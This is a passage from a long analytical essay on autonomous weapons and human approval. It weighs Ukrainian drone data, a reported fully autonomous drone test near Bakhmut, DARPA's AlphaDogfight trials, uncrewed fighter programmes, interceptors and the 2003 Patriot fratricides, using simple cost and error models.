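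The bottom row combines figures from two different units and is deliberately pessimistic. If it were typical, terminal guidance would have achieved little, leaving more to gain, and would barely pay for itself. Jajcay put the cost of a sortie at about $500, and the module adds at most $100. At the row's success rates, a hit costs about $1,160 by hand and $1,200 with guidance. If the success rate instead rises from a novice's 15 per cent by hand to Bondar's 75 per cent with guidance, the cost per hit falls from $3,300 to $800.

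But full autonomy would not necessarily deliver any remaining gain. On about a tenth of the sorties that Jajcay recorded, the drone reached its target but the warhead failed to explode. Nets, dead batteries and lost tracking also stop drones, and letting the drone choose its target without a person would fix none of these problems.

Full autonomy would also add a new way to fail, because the drone would have to recognise its target. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model could identify Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure is the software's own confidence score, which may differ from how often it is right. If a drone chose correctly 80 per cent of the time and then hit 75 per cent of the targets it had chosen, it would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and each hit would take about 1.7 drones. Where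 a pilot could have picked the target, full autonomy would do worse than leaving that choice to the pilot.

The current situation may be worse than that. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, including tanks in open fields. The officer blamed poor training models and expected the problem to be solved eventually.

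### What the calculation leaves out

A count of drones per hit ignores attacks that never take place. Jajcay's 43 per cent success rate excludes missions that headquarters requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that the team declined roughly three to five requests in ten. A weapon that made half of the declined missions possible could be very useful even if it missed more often.

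Terminal guidance, a form of partial autonomy, has already made some missions of this kind possible. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex says that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. The Hornet, another drone from Schmidt's venture, can fly more than 100 kilometres. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, President Zelensky said in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes at ranges beyond 20 kilometres. More drones and better intelligence must account for part of that increase.

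The calculation also leaves out the training, number and safety of operators. A basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, whereas CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Full autonomy could save more labour, since one person could launch many drones without supervising them, though for swarms most of the staff savings come from automating flight. Operators could also work farther from the front, where a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts them, but a longer-range link or a longer flight on autopilot would protect them too.

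The weakness of the drones-per-hit argument is that it covers only attacks in which a pilot can see the target. For full autonomy, the most important case it omits is a target that appears where no link reaches. Semi-autonomous drones score no hits there, however many the force sends. If fully autonomous drones succeeded one time in five, the force would need 5 per hit, which is worse than 1.3 but far better than no hits.

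### Optical fibre and other links

A drone can be controlled through a glass fibre that unwinds from a spool on board as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them, and hills and buildings don't block the signal. The pilot can see the target until impact. Fibre therefore keeps a human in the loop in conditions that are supposed to make human control impossible.

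Jajcay never flew a fibre-optic drone, but he heard from people who had that the fibre can snag on obstacles and can tangle if the drone circles or turns back. Several pilots resisted using it for these reasons. However, the drone saves the power that a radio transmitter would use, and it can sit on the ground for hours waiting for a vehicle. A person can therefore stay in control of a long ambush, which might otherwise seem a natural job for an autonomous weapon.

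The price of fibre has become a serious obstacle. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent reported that a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides buy most of their fibre from China, but Ukraine depends on fibre much less than Russia does.

Advocates of full autonomy can make a fair argument from these prices. A drone with a fibre spool would cost about $2,850, as much as six radio drones with a $100 module each. If software on such a module could choose targets, five out of six of these drones could fail and the cost per hit would still match that of a fibre drone that never missed. This comparison understates the cost of the autonomous weapon, which would need a better camera and computer than the cheapest modules have, and a larger battery to fly as far. It also leaves out the harm from hitting the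 wrong target. But an army that could not afford enough fibre might well still find the argument persuasive.

Radio links are also improving. Some drones now hop between frequencies, and others relay the signal for a drone farther forward. According to Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026), the Hornet appears to stay in contact through a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others, with help from Starlink satellites. If so, a person can still choose which truck to hit in some of the deepest attacks on Russian supply lines, which seem to need full autonomy most.

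### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist published an account of what may be the first deliberate use of fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier and switched to what their developers called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a given area. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying in the interview, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones sent back no video, and nobody could recall them.

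Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted in August that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and probably never would.

If the account is accurate, these weapons were fully autonomous, because people chose only the area and the time. In many other Ukrainian attacks, a pilot picks the target and the drone keeps following it if the link is lost.

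However, the test is very thin evidence of military value. If "a couple" means two, ten drones hit at most three targets, or one for every 3.3 drones. That rate would be better than novice pilots achieve and worse than drones with terminal guidance achieve, but the account omits how many targets were in the area, how heavy the jamming was and what happened to the other drones. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica, notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. A useful trial would have compared them with piloted drones using terminal guidance, sent into a similar area on the same day.

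Kokhanovskyy described a single use, and no wider use seems to have followed. In spring 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts gave Euromaidan Press the impression that no single system could yet navigate, find, select and strike targets without a pilot. One of them, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack", said such systems were "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, also concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

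According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. Ukraine has also supported United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. But the UNITED24 article says the country has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define them. The prohibition therefore seems to rest on ministry rules that officials could change fairly easily. It is unclear whether those rules were in force at the time of the test.

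Some influential people want more autonomy. Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called in April 2026 for drones that can identify targets independently. Such drones could still wait for a person to approve the attack. The deputy defence minister told the BBC, in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that Ukraine had "partly implemented" the idea of highly autonomous interceptors in some devices.

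Kyiv has not explained why nobody repeated the test. An InternetUA journalist suggests that such attacks need careful planning and risk killing friendly troops or civilians. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same article said that the unit's pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and took great care to avoid civilian deaths.

The risk to friendly troops probably matters most near the front line, where Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be a few hundred metres apart and look similar from the air. An army could reduce this risk by sending the drones deeper into enemy territory, but they would meet more civilian traffic there, on roads the army could not check beforehand. So where a lost link makes full autonomy most useful, its mistakes would also be hard to prevent or even discover.

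Russia may be less cautious. Its Tyuvik attack drones home in on targets operators have already chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that wreckage from a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia indicated that a drone had selected its own target.

### Is the link failing earlier?

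Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can lock on to a target before the link fails, so the lock must work from beyond the jammer's range. If jammers come to outrange the lock, drones will lose contact before anyone has chosen a target, and full autonomy will become more valuable.

In the published figures, drones could lock on to a target from farther away than jammers could reach. A jammer that protects a radius of 300 metres can stop a drone whose pilot has to steer it all the way in, but not one that locks on from 2,000 metres. To cover that distance, the jammer would need about 44 times the power, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter that strong is easier for the enemy to find. It also grounds friendly drones over a wider area, which was already a problem for both sides when Jajcay was there.

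The lock also has limits. "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable once a target is only a few pixels across, and that good cameras, especially thermal ones, are costly. According to CSIS, onboard software could recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Fog, smoke and camouflage reduce that range. Russia's long-range jammers can break the link many kilometres before a drone gets near its target, and Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming 60 kilometres wide along the border.

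These figures don't show which side is gaining, because they omit how far drones were from their targets when they lost contact. Jajcay's 31 per cent, for example, combines losses at the last moment with losses on the way. The growth of longer-range strikes in 2026 suggests that Ukraine has kept pace so far through better target locks and links, but Russian jammers may catch up with the new networks.

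A simple calculation shows how much would be at stake. Suppose that a force uses semi-autonomous drones but allows them to choose their own target if the link fails before the pilot has picked one. The extra hits come to:

extra hits per sortie = share of links lost early × chance of choosing correctly × chance of hitting the chosen target

The table uses the same illustrative values as before, 80 per cent for choosing correctly and 75 per cent for hitting.

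| Links lost before a target is chosen | Hits per 100 sorties, semi-autonomous | Hits per 100 sorties if drones may then choose for themselves | Wrong choices per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 74 | 2 |
| 30% | 53 | 71 | 6 |
| 50% | 38 | 68 | 10 |

At 10 per cent, full autonomy adds 6 hits to 68, and an army might reasonably give up those 6 to avoid the mistakes. At 50 per cent, it nearly doubles the hits and would be much more tempting. But the mistakes rise in proportion, with one wrong choice for every three extra hits in each row. An army could lower that ratio by letting drones choose for themselves only where it was confident there were no civilians or friendly troops. Or it could spend the money on fibre and relays to keep the pilot in contact for longer.

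## Fighting an opponent whose weapons are autonomous

A jammer can force a weapon to act alone by cutting it off from its crew. Autonomous enemy weapons might also create pressure to act without human approval, even when communications work, because they can attack before anyone has approved a response. Advocates of full autonomy therefore argue that waiting for approval means losing to autonomous weapons.

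### When waiting loses the fight

That is true only if the opposing weapons meet directly, seconds decide the outcome, and a person has to give approval during the fight instead of before it.

Weapons on opposite sides often never meet. If Russian drones attack trucks behind the Ukrainian line while Ukrainian drones attack trucks behind the Russian one, the drones don't threaten each other. Removing the human operators from Ukraine's attacks would not protect Ukraine's trucks. Direct fights between ground robots also seem to be rare. At a May 2025 event transcribed in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar said that shooting was the least useful and least common job for ground robots in Ukraine because they had trouble aiming precisely.

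When weapons do fight each other, a delay for human approval changes the result only if it reverses the order in which they fire. A machine that would have fired 10 seconds before its opponent still fires first after a 5-second wait, and one that would have fired too late loses with or without the wait. A 5-second wait can lose the fight only if the machine would otherwise have fired first by less than 5 seconds.

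A simple model shows how often that might happen. Suppose that two identical machines are each looking for a shot at the other, each is equally likely to get one at any moment, and whichever fires first wins. If one of them has to wait for approval once it has a shot, its chance of winning is:

0.5 × e^(−delay ÷ average time to get a shot)

| Average time to get a shot | Approval before the fight | 2-second approval during it | 5-second approval during it |
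|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50% | 34% | 18% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 49% | 48% |

In the worst case, the side that waits for human approval loses more than four machines for each one it destroys, which no army could accept for long. When it takes an average of 2 minutes to get a shot, the penalty for waiting almost disappears. The model also somewhat overstates this penalty, since a machine could ask for permission as soon as it recognised the enemy and keep manoeuvring while it waited.

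### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Air combat is the best test of the premise, because fighters meet directly and a close-range fight, or dogfight, can end in seconds. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against one another. Heron Systems' agent won, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in all five of their fights.

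Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the Lockheed Martin agent that finished second. A fighter damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone that extended from the fighter's nose. The cone was 2 degrees wide and covered distances from 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost. Inside the cone, the damage depended on distance:

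damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

An aircraft that starts with a health of 1 survives in the attacker's cone for one second at a range of 500 feet and for two and a half seconds at 2,000 feet. At 2,000 feet, the cone is about 70 feet across, not much more than the length of an F-16, so the attacker has to point its nose very accurately.

Each fight between Heron's agent and Banger began from a neutral position, in which neither side had an advantage. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, reports that the agent usually won at the merge, when the two fighters first pass each other. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger never fired a shot. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one unusual program.

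However, the simulator helped the AI by giving it the exact position, speed, orientation and health of its opponent, without sensor noise. The AI could also adjust its controls 50 times a second. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that was supposed to provide matching information, but no person can read a display and respond at that rate. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect information was unrealistic. The guns were also unrealistic. Fortune (2020) compared them to a laser beam, whereas real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target.

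Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". He suggested that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulation (The Next Web, 2020).

A more important limitation for the question of human approval is that nobody had to decide whether to attack, because the only other aircraft in the sky was always the enemy. To measure how much approval would handicap an agent, DARPA could have had two copies of Heron's agent fight each other and required a person to authorise one copy's attacks. If the person had to approve each burst of gunfire, that copy would almost certainly lose, because its opponent could destroy it in less time than an approval takes. If the person approved attacking the enemy aircraft once, before the merge, the two copies would be evenly matched.

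DARPA was not trying to remove people from command. In its *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek described a future in which the AI handles the dogfight while a pilot on board supervises several aircraft as a "battle manager".

### From simulation to real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

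The AI-flown X-62A began dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023, after 21 test flights. The two aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some fights began head-on, and others with one side at a disadvantage. The safety pilots never had to take control from the AI.

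Before these flights, engineers had to teach the agents to avoid turns that would break the aircraft and to follow human pilots' training rules. The agents that won the simulated fights had learned neither, according to Defense News (2024). Some of their advantage in simulation may therefore have come from manoeuvres that a real fighter could not survive or a human pilot would not attempt.

The Air Force has not revealed who won. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials refused to give the win–loss ratio for national security reasons. Kendall's remark in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely" may have referred to these flights or to the simulations, which the AI consistently won. The commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school, Colonel James Valpiani, told reporters in 2024 that there was still no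 way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning as safe to fly.

A test in April 2026 addressed the complaint about perfect information. AI agents on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). This is good evidence that AI can find and reach another aircraft without a simulator supplying that aircraft's position. Intercepts do not test whether AI can judge if the aircraft is an enemy.

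### Who fires the missile?

The US Air Force is also buying uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed ones. It has ordered two types into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*). Anduril's YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in mid-2026, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first in November. The YFQ-42A's target was digital (Stassis, 2026, Defense News), so the test showed that the aircraft could launch a missile but not that it could win a fight.

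U.S. officials have described the human role in Collaborative Combat Aircraft in different ways. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. But General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes at the Pentagon, told the press that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

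These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular enemy aircraft and the CCA then handles the launch, which would make it semi-autonomous. If the "parameters" describe a type of target and an area, the CCA would choose what to attack, and the first statement would be hard to defend. Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) describes an October flight in which an F-22 pilot gave one of these aircraft "high-level directives", which could mean either arrangement.

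Australia's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat may also be semi-autonomous rather than fully autonomous. Before it fired a missile in a test, a crewed E-7 radar aircraft handed it the target and commanders then gave it the authority to engage, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*. If people on the E-7 had chosen that target, the MQ-28 was semi-autonomous even though it fired by itself. Boeing and the Australian government have not fully disclosed how the aircraft is controlled.

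Long-range missiles make human approval easier than it would be in a gunfight. If two fighters start 60 kilometres apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 600 metres per second, they close 3 kilometres, or 5 per cent of the distance, during a 5-second approval. If they were 2,000 feet apart, they would pass each other in about one second. A pilot who approves targets at long range therefore gives up little, and the CCA can still dodge, turn and fire at machine speed if the fight becomes a dogfight. But if an enemy appears at close range before anyone has approved an attack on it, a CCA that has to wait for approval could well lose.

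### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Drones already intercept other drones regularly over Ukraine. Ukrainian developers built small interceptors to chase Russian reconnaissance drones, and crews now also use them against Shaheds. Some interceptors have fixed wings and others are quadcopters, depending on the altitude they have to work at.

The Shahed drone is an unusual opponent for this argument. It needs no human approval once it is in the air, but a person normally chose its target before launch, and it generally does not shoot at the interceptor chasing it. Defenders have to stop it before it reaches its target, but they rarely have to shoot first. The contest is closer to air defence against a slow missile than to a dogfight, and the key factor is how long the defenders have to decide whether to fire.

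The automated interceptor that Ukraine has tested in the Kharkiv region, described earlier, leaves one part of the job to its operator:

| Stage of the interception | Hand-flown interceptor | Automated interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and ordering the attack | Person | Person, using a screen |
| Flying towards the target | Person | Software |
| Finding the target once nearby | Person, watching video | Software |
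| Steering into the target | Person | Software |

Not every crew has such equipment. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) includes a photograph from 1 September 2026 of a Ukrainian soldier remotely controlling a P1-SUN interceptor.

The published success rates are of little use for estimating what removing the operator would add, because none comes from a comparison of interceptors that wait for an operator's click with identical ones that choose for themselves. UNITED24 Media's figure of "as high as 95%" has no published sample, and the defence ministry's 95 per cent is a share of the work, not a hit rate. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, puts the accuracy of AI-assisted drones at around 80 per cent, but that figure is for attacks on ground targets.

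Waiting for human approval before launch lengthens an interceptor's chase more when the target is faster. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and chases a drone that flies at 200 km/h. If approval delays the launch by 5 seconds, the interceptor needs an extra 10 seconds of flight to catch up. If the drone flies at 280 km/h, the same delay adds 70 seconds of flight, which may drain the interceptor's battery or let the drone reach its target. The operator can avoid much of this by launching the interceptor at once and approving the target during the flight.

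### Attacking machines and attacking people

Letting a weapon attack incoming machines without waiting for human approval seems much less dangerous than letting it search for people or vehicles. An interceptor that mistakes one drone for another usually just wrecks both itself and the other drone, while a drone that hunts vehicles may kill everyone inside a civilian truck it mistakes for an army truck. Drones in flight are also easier to recognise than vehicles because of their height and speed.

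General Murray drew a line in roughly this place, and so does the Pentagon's review exemption for supervised defences that fire only at objects.

However, people can still be hurt when the target is uncrewed. Bondar said at the CSIS event that evacuating wounded soldiers was one of the most useful jobs for Ukrainian ground robots. A weapon allowed to destroy any enemy ground robot could therefore kill a wounded soldier being carried by one. An autonomous fighter may attack a piloted aircraft. Interceptors that miss, and the wreckage of drones they hit, can also fall on people.

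The distinction is hardest to apply near civilian aircraft. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022, which removed most of the aircraft an interceptor might hit by mistake. Around a working airport, speed and height would be much poorer clues. A light aeroplane can fly about as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed, and a jet-powered drone at 600 km/h is no faster than many descending airliners.

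The expected number of mistaken attacks is:

mistaken attacks per day = crewed aircraft in range per day × chance of mistaking one for a drone

Suppose 500 flights a day pass within range of an interceptor whose software mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy drone. If the interceptor attacked everything it identified as a drone, it would attack a crewed aircraft every 20 days on average. No government could accept that, even if most of these attacks missed. An interceptor at a busy airport might therefore endanger more civilians than a drone that attacks vehicles on a road used only by an army.

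Most airliners carry transponders, which broadcast their identity by radio, so checking for that signal would prevent many of these mistakes. But some small aircraft have no transponder, and any transponder can fail. An operator could also call air traffic control or look at a list of expected flights. A drone detected 5 kilometres away and flying at 200 km/h arrives in 90 seconds, which leaves time for a quick check. At 600 km/h it arrives in 30 seconds, which may not be enough.

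The distinction between machines and people is therefore useful, but how useful depends on where the weapon operates. An air force has a good case for letting interceptors attack without approval in airspace it has closed to crewed aircraft and over land where wreckage will do little harm. The same interceptor should wait for a person's approval when it guards an airport that is still open.

### Studying and exploiting a machine

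An enemy that faces the same software every day can learn how it behaves. If an interceptor always approaches from behind or always attacks the nearest drone, the enemy can plan for that. Having a human involved might therefore be an advantage against an autonomous opponent, because people can notice its patterns and do something unexpected.

ARI warns that adversaries will turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". They might corrupt the data a system learns from, feed it misleading images or manipulate its behaviour. Kirichenko also expects adversaries to learn to exploit the weaknesses of a side that depends too heavily on AI.

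Both give this warning without experimental evidence, though Kirichenko repeats historical examples from Treston Wheat, an analyst who teaches at Georgetown University. When the United States became very good at intercepting communications, al-Qaeda switched to paper messages and couriers. In the 2006 Lebanon war, Hezbollah used fire-suppression blankets to hide missile launch sites from Israeli aircraft. These examples show that enemies adapt to technology, but they are weak evidence that a human in the loop prevents such adaptation, because people were making the decisions on the American and Israeli sides.

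AlphaDogfight was a small, direct test of fighting an autonomous opponent. Banger had watched Heron's agent in its earlier fights and tried to counter its attacks with evasive manoeuvres, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The agent could not learn during the contest. In the fifth fight, Banger escaped the early attacks by turning sharply out of the plane in which the agent was manoeuvring. For a few seconds the agent could not point its gun low enough, but it then got behind Banger and won.

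So in that contest, knowing how the machine behaved helped the human survive longer but not win. But Banger had at most 25 minutes of fighting to find a weakness. An army at war might study the same weapon for months, capture some and test tricks on them. Any trick that worked would also be more useful than one that might fool only a single pilot, because it would work on every copy of the program until engineers fixed it.

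Engineers can make such weaknesses harder to find. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran AlphaDogfight trained its own agents against a pool of their earlier versions, so that they did not learn habits that worked against only one opponent. Lockheed Martin's agent learned by a method that adds a bonus for variety:

training score = expected reward + α × entropy

Entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its choices, and α sets the size of the bonus. An agent trained with this bonus learns to keep two equally good moves available instead of settling on one. The bonus was meant to make the agent explore more during training, but designers could keep some of the randomness in combat to make its flying harder to predict. They would have to limit the randomness to manoeuvres, because a weapon should not choose its targets partly at random.

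Human approval can also be predictable. An enemy that knows a weapon waits 5 seconds for permission can show itself for four.

Whether human approval helps therefore depends on which weakness the enemy is exploiting. If the weakness is in how a drone flies, a person who only approves targets cannot fix it during the fight, although commanders can change the plan or have the software updated before the next one. Approval is more useful when the drone has trouble recognising targets. A Ukrainian drone pilot known as "Kasper" told Kirichenko that AI could help with targeting only after a human had identified the threat. An operator with a clear picture might notice that a supposed Shahed is a cheap decoy and save the interceptor for a real one. With a blurred picture or a better decoy, the operator would waste the interceptor anyway, a few seconds later than an autonomous system would.

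## What the human adds, and when the approval is empty

Human approval takes time and sometimes means losing the target. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the person prevents a mistaken attack by the weapon, and on how much harm that attack would have done.

Scharre distinguishes three roles that people play in an attack. As essential operators, they do something the weapon cannot, such as steering. As moral agents, they judge whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to others. As fail-safes, they stop the weapon if it malfunctions or if circumstances change. Terminal guidance now does much of the steering, so the dispute over approval is mostly about moral judgement and the ability to stop the weapon.

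One American crew filled all three roles on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. Two F-15E fighters went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a weapon that a crew member steered using infrared video from a camera in its nose. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters but could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

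People had approved that target before launch, and a missile that flew to the coordinates by itself would probably have hit the church. The second look, which took about nine seconds, prevented this.

### Context and deception

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov had no better sensor than the computer did, but he knew something about how wars start that nobody had programmed into it.

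People can also recognise some tricks that fool software. ARI describes an experiment where a few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit sign. Scharre writes that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as an enemy ruse, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base can assume they were sent by mistake.

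But people often have no better information than the machine. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that people should keep making lethal decisions in ground combat, though he accepts that software that flags contradictions might have helped. His case is better evidence for giving commanders such software than for the reliability of human judgement.

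### Damage before correction

Scharre measures risk partly by "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it. This depends on what the weapon carries, what is around it, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach. He gives no formula, but for a weapon that has begun attacking the wrong targets, the idea amounts to:

damage potential = harm per wrong attack × wrong attacks before correction

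Suppose an air-defence battery holds 16 missiles, fires one every 15 seconds and starts mistaking friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. If nobody can intervene, it may fire all 16. If a crew supervises it but needs two minutes to understand the problem and shut it down, it fires about 8. If the crew approves each shot and recognises the mistake right after the first one, it fires 1. Every other battery with the same fault adds to the damage.

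The crew can stop after one shot only if it finds out that the shot was wrong. Supervision, too, can give what Scharre calls "merely the illusion of control". He compares it to giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed.

### What an error costs

Suppose two weapons with the same recognition software each encounter 100 possible targets. The software is right about 95 of them and wrong about 5. One weapon attacks all 100 immediately. The other waits for approval from a person, who catches 3 of the 5 errors, but 10 of the real targets escape during the wait. If every attack hits, the faster weapon destroys 95 real targets and 5 wrong ones, while the weapon with human approval destroys 85 real targets and 2 wrong ones.

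To compare them, count each real target as 1 point and subtract a cost for each error:

score = real targets hit − (cost of an error × wrong targets hit)

| Cost of one error, in real targets | Score of the faster weapon | Score with human approval | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 83 | Faster weapon |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | Faster weapon, barely |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | Human approval |
| 10 | 45 | 65 | Human approval |
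| 20 | −5 | 45 | Human approval |

The preference changes at:

break-even cost = real targets lost to delay ÷ errors caught

Here that ratio is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. The faster weapon is better when a mistake only wastes an interceptor on a decoy over an empty field. Approval is better when the missile could hit a friendly aircraft or a bus, because that is far worse than letting 3.3 enemy drones through.

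The harm an error must do to justify approval also depends on how long targets stay. In the earlier model of disappearing targets, a 10-second approval is worthwhile at an average stay of 10 minutes even if the harm from an error is only about half the value of a real target. At an average stay of 30 seconds, the harm has to equal the value of about 9 real targets.

Many people would object to weighing a dead civilian against a destroyed truck, and the laws of war do not let an army make up for attacking civilians by destroying more tanks. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the case for approval depends on the share of errors the person catches. If the person catches none, approval loses 10 targets and prevents no errors, however serious the errors are.

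### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of human control over a highly automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

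Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, recounts its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step. After the war, the Army had great confidence in automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

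The first shootdown happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for the crew. The object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered designs from around the world, not just Iraq's, and the Tornado's descent met them.

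The battery crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and had little information about the surrounding airspace. They fired, from a range of 25 km according to FlightGlobal, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

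The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. ARI puts the time at under ten seconds and cites Hawley, who gives no such figure. The inquiry is the better source, since it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. A minute is several times as long as American destroyer captains later had against Houthi ballistic missiles, so lack of time alone does not explain the mistake. The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

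Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

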